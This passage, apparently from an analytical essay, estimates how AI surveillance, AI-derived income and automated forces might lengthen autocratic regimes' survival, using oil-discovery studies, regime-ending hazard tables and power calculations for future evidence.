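None of these regimes collapsed immediately. By contrast, Saddam Hussein's regime fell in 2003 because a foreign army invaded and occupied Iraq. An air strike or a raid can remove a leader but leave in place his ministers, generals and police, who then have the same reasons to agree on a successor as after a natural death. There are too few cases to tell how often this happens. Venezuela suggests that a foreign power can also change what a regime does without replacing it.

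AI could make foreign attacks more dangerous to a ruler. The cameras he uses to track dissidents also record his own guards and drivers, so an enemy who hacked them could use them to find him. Drones could reach him without an invasion. Improved air defences might offset some of this, and nuclear weapons, which neither Maduro nor Khamenei had, probably deter such attacks better. But even a dictator with complete control over his population could be unable to stop a country with much better AI from removing him, especially if coup-proofing had weakened his army.

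### Oil as a guide to AI income

Most governments depend on taxing people's work, so rulers lose money if workers strike or leave. AI might remove this constraint by producing wealth with very few workers. No ruler yet relies mainly on AI income. The closest tested comparison is oil, which also brings in a lot of money with little labour.

*Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (Brausmann and Grieg, 2023) studies discoveries of giant fields, which hold at least 500 million barrels of recoverable oil or the equivalent in gas. Comparing rulers by oil income could be misleading, because a leader who feels threatened may decide to pump more. A leader can also order a search for new fields but can't choose when it will succeed, so the timing of discoveries is close to random. The data cover 527 autocratic leaders since the late nineteenth century, of whom 79 found at least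 one giant field.

Brausmann and Grieg count a leader as having made a discovery only from the year he made it, which avoids the timing problem in the study of term limits. They also reran the analysis as if each discovery had happened five years earlier and found no effect, which suggests that the leaders who found oil weren't already becoming safer.

One study concludes that a giant discovery makes a leader 30% to 50% less likely to be irregularly removed by domestic opponents in a given year. The estimates in its main results are larger, at 44% to 68%. By one estimate, a leader who would otherwise have fallen in five years lasts about eleven and a half.

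Most of the benefit seems to come from delaying coups. A discovery roughly tripled or quadrupled the time until the first coup attempt. Attempts were also less likely to succeed after a discovery (5 of 23, compared with 63 of 163 without one), but that difference could be due to chance. Fields usually take six to eight years to start producing, so leaders may benefit at first by borrowing against future income. Discoveries in a leader's first three years cut his risk by about two thirds, while later ones had no statistically clear effect.

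Oil companies may prefer to explore where rulers look secure, but the effect remained after Brausmann and Grieg adjusted for the amount of drilling. Their results apply to individual leaders rather than regimes, and they found no strong evidence that oil discoveries prevent democratisation.

The wider research on oil is mixed. According to Brausmann and Grieg, Haber and Menaldo found no evidence in two centuries of data that rising oil income goes with authoritarian rule. But Andersen and Ross found a link in the same data when they allowed for a change around 1980, after many governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies. Researchers also disagree about whether oil fuels civil wars. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data on leaders of all kinds, natural-resource income worth an extra 10% of national output goes with about a 17% lower risk of domestic removal.

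Like oilfields, data centres are few enough for a government to guard and tax. But an oilfield stays in place for decades, while AI income depends on chips that soon become outdated and that few companies can make, so foreign suppliers could cut a ruler off. A giant oil discovery also enriches one government but not its neighbours, whereas AI could enrich many governments at once, along with companies that might challenge them.

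Plotters might also gain less by seizing AI income than by seizing oil. Whoever captures the state usually gets the oil, but AI income might depend on engineers who could leave or sabotage the systems. Those engineers would then have power over the ruler too. Advanced AI might make soldiers and most other workers unnecessary, which oil money has never done. A ruler with AI income could therefore need his people much less than any oil-rich dictator has, while facing far more people who had lost their jobs. The estimate of 30% to 50% can't capture either effect.

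### Economic crisis as a trigger

Income from a single source can also fall suddenly. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) expect economic shocks to raise the risk of a mass uprising but to have only a modest effect on the risk of a coup. Other research, including the study led by Gassebner, finds that slow growth also makes coups more likely.

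An ordinary recession seems to increase a ruler's danger only slightly. The estimates in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's earlier study imply that if growth is five percentage points lower, the risk of a coup or revolt is about 18% higher, so a yearly risk of 6% would rise to about 7%.

Much depends on what people already think of the government, which that average doesn't show. Kazakhstan has plenty of oil, and its economy was growing when the price of fuel rose in January 2022. But people were already deeply unhappy with the political system, and the increase set off the protests that ended Nazarbayev's influence. A ruler with a large AI income could easily afford to reverse a price rise like that, but he would have to realise how angry people were before the protests began.

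## How much longer would rule last if AI closed some exit routes?

AI surveillance might prevent some uprisings without making a foreign invasion less likely. How much longer a regime would then last depends on how much of its total risk of losing power came from uprisings.

The data from Geddes and colleagues allow a rough calculation. They cover 280 autocratic regimes and 4,587 country-years between 1946 and 2010. By the end of 2010, 57 of the regimes were still in power and 223 had ended. The counts in the table come from *all_gwf_periods*, the documentation for a version of the data. Dividing each count by 4,587 gives an average yearly risk.

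| How the regime ended | Regimes | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 77 | 1.7% |
| Lost election | 59 | 1.3% |
| Popular uprising | 38 | 0.8% |
| Insurgency or civil war | 17 | 0.4% |
| Other | 32 | 0.7% |
| All endings | 223 | 4.9% |

The "other" endings include foreign invasions, the collapse of the state, and cases in which insiders or a new leader rewrote the regime's rules. *Regime Failure*, the University of Gothenburg's QoG guide to the same data, has no category for failed succession, so if a regime fell to a coup soon after its leader died, its end is counted as a coup.

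If the total hazard $h$ is constant, a regime lasts another $1/h$ years on average and has an even chance of lasting at least another $\ln 2/h$ years, the median. At 4.9% a year, the mean is 21 years and the median is 14. Geddes and colleagues also report a median of 14 years, so a constant hazard describes the typical regime fairly well.

### Closing one route after another

Suppose that AI completely closed some of these routes and left the others as they were.

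| Routes closed | Yearly risk left | Mean years left | Median years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 21 | 14 |
| Half of coups | 4.0% | 25 | 17 |
| All coups | 3.2% | 31 | 22 |
| Coups and uprisings | 2.4% | 42 | 29 |
| Coups, uprisings and insurgencies | 2.0% | 50 | 35 |
| All of these and lost elections | 0.7% | 143 | 99 |

For the median regime to last 100 years, the total risk of a regime ending has to be below about 0.7% a year. The risk would still be slightly above that if a regime prevented every coup, uprising, insurgency and election defeat, which together account for 191 of the 223 endings.

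Closing an exit route adds more years to a ruler's time in power if he has already closed the others. Preventing all uprisings would add about 4 years by itself, but 11 years if he had already eliminated coups, because uprisings would then make up a larger share of his remaining risk. This gives a ruler who is already fairly safe a strong reason to close the remaining routes, though it doesn't make them any easier to close.

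Suppose a more fragile regime faces yearly risks of 3% from coups, 1% from uprisings, 1.5% from failed successions, 0.5% from foreign force and 1% from everything else. Its total risk is 7%, so it can expect to last about 14 more years. Halving the coup risk raises that to 18 years, and removing coups and uprisings raises it to 33. If failed succession were the only danger left, the regime would last 67 years on average, though half of such regimes would fall within 46 years.

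In the more recent period from 2001 to 2017, protests ended more dictatorships than coups did. At the rates Frantz and colleagues report for those years, eliminating coups would add less than 3 years to a mean duration of 26 years, while eliminating protests would add 8.

The decline in coups had little to do with AI. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write in *The Foreign Policy Essay* that the shift in Western governments' priorities after the Cold War almost certainly contributed to it. If great-power rivalry brought coups back, protection against them would become more valuable again.

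### When one danger replaces another

These results assume a substitution rate $s$ of zero, meaning that none of the removed risk comes back by other routes. The next table shows the mean years left for three values of $s$, again starting from 21 years.

| Routes closed | $s = 0$ | $s = 0.25$ | $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coups | 31 | 28 | 25 |
| Coups and uprisings | 42 | 34 | 28 |
| Coups, uprisings and insurgencies | 50 | 37 | 29 |
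| All of these and lost elections | 143 | 58 | 36 |

If half of the coup risk returns through other exit routes, eliminating coups adds only about 4 years instead of 11, so the ruler loses more than half of the benefit. This substitution matters even more to a ruler who closes nearly every route. If half of the risk he removes returns, his regime's expected duration falls from 143 years to 36.

Failed successions could replace coups as a way regimes fall, simply because more leaders would stay in power until they died. Between 1946 and 2012, 79 autocrats died of natural causes in office, about one for every 58 years of autocratic rule. Each death raised the risk that the regime would fall within a year by about 8 percentage points, from the usual 5%. Averaged over 58 years, that adds 0.14 points to the annual risk. If every leader ruled for 25 years and then died in office, it would add 0.32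 points.

If the ruler's precautions against coups also weakened his army enough to double the risk from insurgents, that would add another 0.4 points. Eliminating coups would then lengthen the regime's expected life by about 6 years instead of 11. In highly personalised dictatorships, about 22% of which collapsed when the leader died, the gain would be about 5 years.

These figures come from rulers who relied on human soldiers, and $s$ could be much lower for a ruler with reliably loyal machines.

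### Crises that raise several risks at once

Even if coup-proofing had no side effects, preventing coups might save fewer regimes than coups have ended, because the same crisis can produce both a coup and an uprising.

Economic trouble is the best-documented example. Djuve and colleagues estimate its effect on regimes between 1946 and 2013, using the regime endings that Geddes and colleagues identified. When a country's growth is 10 percentage points lower, its regime's odds of collapsing the following year are about 58% higher. That would raise the risk for an average autocracy from 4.9% to about 7.5%. Since 1789, slow growth has made coups and uprisings more likely, but not reforms led by rulers.

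Elections can also bring several dangers at once. *Autocratic Elections* points out that a regime may lose the vote, or that the election may set off protests, a revolution or a coup. A ruler who rigs the count avoids losing the vote but may provoke protests.

Suppose that a severe crisis has a 4% chance of happening each year. In each crisis, a coup has a 50% chance of ending the regime, and if no coup does, an uprising has a 50% chance of ending it. Coups then account for 2 percentage points of yearly risk and uprisings for 1. If all other dangers add 2 points, the total yearly risk is 5%, and the regime would last 20 years on average.

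In half of the crises that would have ended in a coup, an uprising now ends the regime instead. The risk therefore falls to 4% and the mean rises to 25 years, compared with 3% and 33 years if we just subtracted the coups. This has the same effect as a substitution rate of 0.5, even though preventing coups didn't make anyone more likely to rebel.

AI could also introduce a common cause of failure, since a ruler might use one system to watch his officers, identify protesters and direct his troops. If that system eliminated coups, uprisings and insurgencies, his regime would last 50 years on average. But if there were also a 1% chance each year that the system failed and brought the regime down, the average would be only 34 years.

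It is hard to measure how closely real risks are linked. Goemans tested whether different ways of losing office were independent, using data on 2,130 leaders between 1919 and 2003. Regular and irregular exits passed both of his tests. When he separated removals by foreign forces from other irregular exits, they failed one of the two tests, perhaps because a ruler who is losing a war is also in more danger from his own officers. But these tests depend on a particular statistical model. A record of when and how rulers fell can't settle the question by itself, because completely independent risks could have produced any such record.

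### If the risk changes over time

A constant hazard can be estimated from just the number of endings and the number of years in which they could have happened. But real risks differ between regimes and change over time.

Very long survival is more common when regimes differ in their risk of losing power than when they all face the average risk. If every regime faced a 2% yearly risk, 14% would last a century. If half faced 1% and half faced 3%, 21% would. Someone who thinks a single regime's yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3% should likewise give it a 21% chance of lasting a century, even though the average of the two risks is 2%.

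AI's effect may also fade as opponents learn how to avoid it. If AI permanently halved the total risk of 4.9%, a regime's expected life would double from 21 years to 41. If the risk returned to its old level after 15 years, its expected life would be only 27 years. But if AI kept improving faster than opponents adapted, the regime could last much longer than 41 years.

### What the next ten years could show

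The most useful evidence would come from comparing regimes that use AI surveillance heavily with similar regimes that don't. Suppose the two groups are equally large. Let $\lambda$ be the yearly risk in the comparison group, and $r$ the heavy users' risk as a fraction of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and only a 5% chance of finding one when there is none, researchers need roughly this many regime-years in each group:

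$$N = \frac{7.85\,(1+r)}{\lambda\,(1-r)^2}$$

A regime-year is one regime observed for one year. Between 1946 and 2010 there were about 70 autocracies at a time, so a decade provides about 700 regime-years. The table shows how long researchers would have to wait to detect a halving of each risk, based on the rates since 2000.

| Risk that AI halves | Yearly risk without AI | Regime-years needed in total | Waiting time |
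|---|---|---|---|
| Any collapse | 3.8% | 2,500 | 35 years |
| Collapse through protest | 0.9% | 10,800 | 150 years |
| Collapse through a coup | 0.3% | 27,500 | 390 years |

With a decade of data, researchers could reliably detect an effect only if AI cut the total risk of collapse by more than 80%. Detection would take even longer if few regimes used AI heavily, or if nearly all of them did.

Researchers could learn faster from events that happen more often. Powell and Thyne list about six times as many coup attempts as Geddes and colleagues list regime-ending coups, although some of those attempts were against democracies. Protests are even more common, with at least one in 58% of regime-years. About 85 regime-years of data would be enough to detect whether that share had halved. But counting protests and coup attempts wouldn't show whether those that still happen have become more dangerous.

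Ten years of data could still change people's estimates without meeting the usual standard of proof. Suppose half of the 70 autocracies use AI heavily, and 3.8% of those would fall each year without it. Over a decade, about 13 would fall if AI made no difference, and six or seven if it halved the risk. If only five fell, that would be 24 times as likely if AI had halved the risk as if it had made no difference. Eight falls would be three times as likely if AI had halved the risk, while 13 would be about 11 times as likely if it had made no difference.

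Those odds assume that the heavy users would otherwise have been as vulnerable as the regimes in the comparison group. Researchers would have to match regimes by type, age, wealth and history of coups, and record each regime's use of AI before seeing whether it fell. Matching can't fully solve the problem, because frightened rulers may buy more surveillance and well-organised ones may use it better. A better test would use changes in access to AI unrelated to a ruler's safety, as might happen if export controls cut off one dictator's supply of chips because of a dispute between his supplier and a third country.

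Researchers would also need to record every kind of ending. If regimes that used surveillance heavily had half as many uprisings but fell just as often, the substitution rate would be close to 1. Surveillance would have changed how these regimes fell without making them last longer. If coups and uprisings both became rarer and no other kind of ending became more common, the high estimates in the tables above would be more plausible.

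Some single events would also be informative. If machines put down a mutiny without help from loyal soldiers, that would demonstrate a capability no government is publicly known to have today. If the technicians who ran such a force overthrew a ruler, their coup would show that automation had opened a new exit route. The absence of such a coup would be weaker evidence. If 20 regimes relied on automated forces for ten years and none fell to its technicians, the yearly risk of one could still be as high as 1.5%, nearly as high as the risk from military coups between 1946 and 2010.
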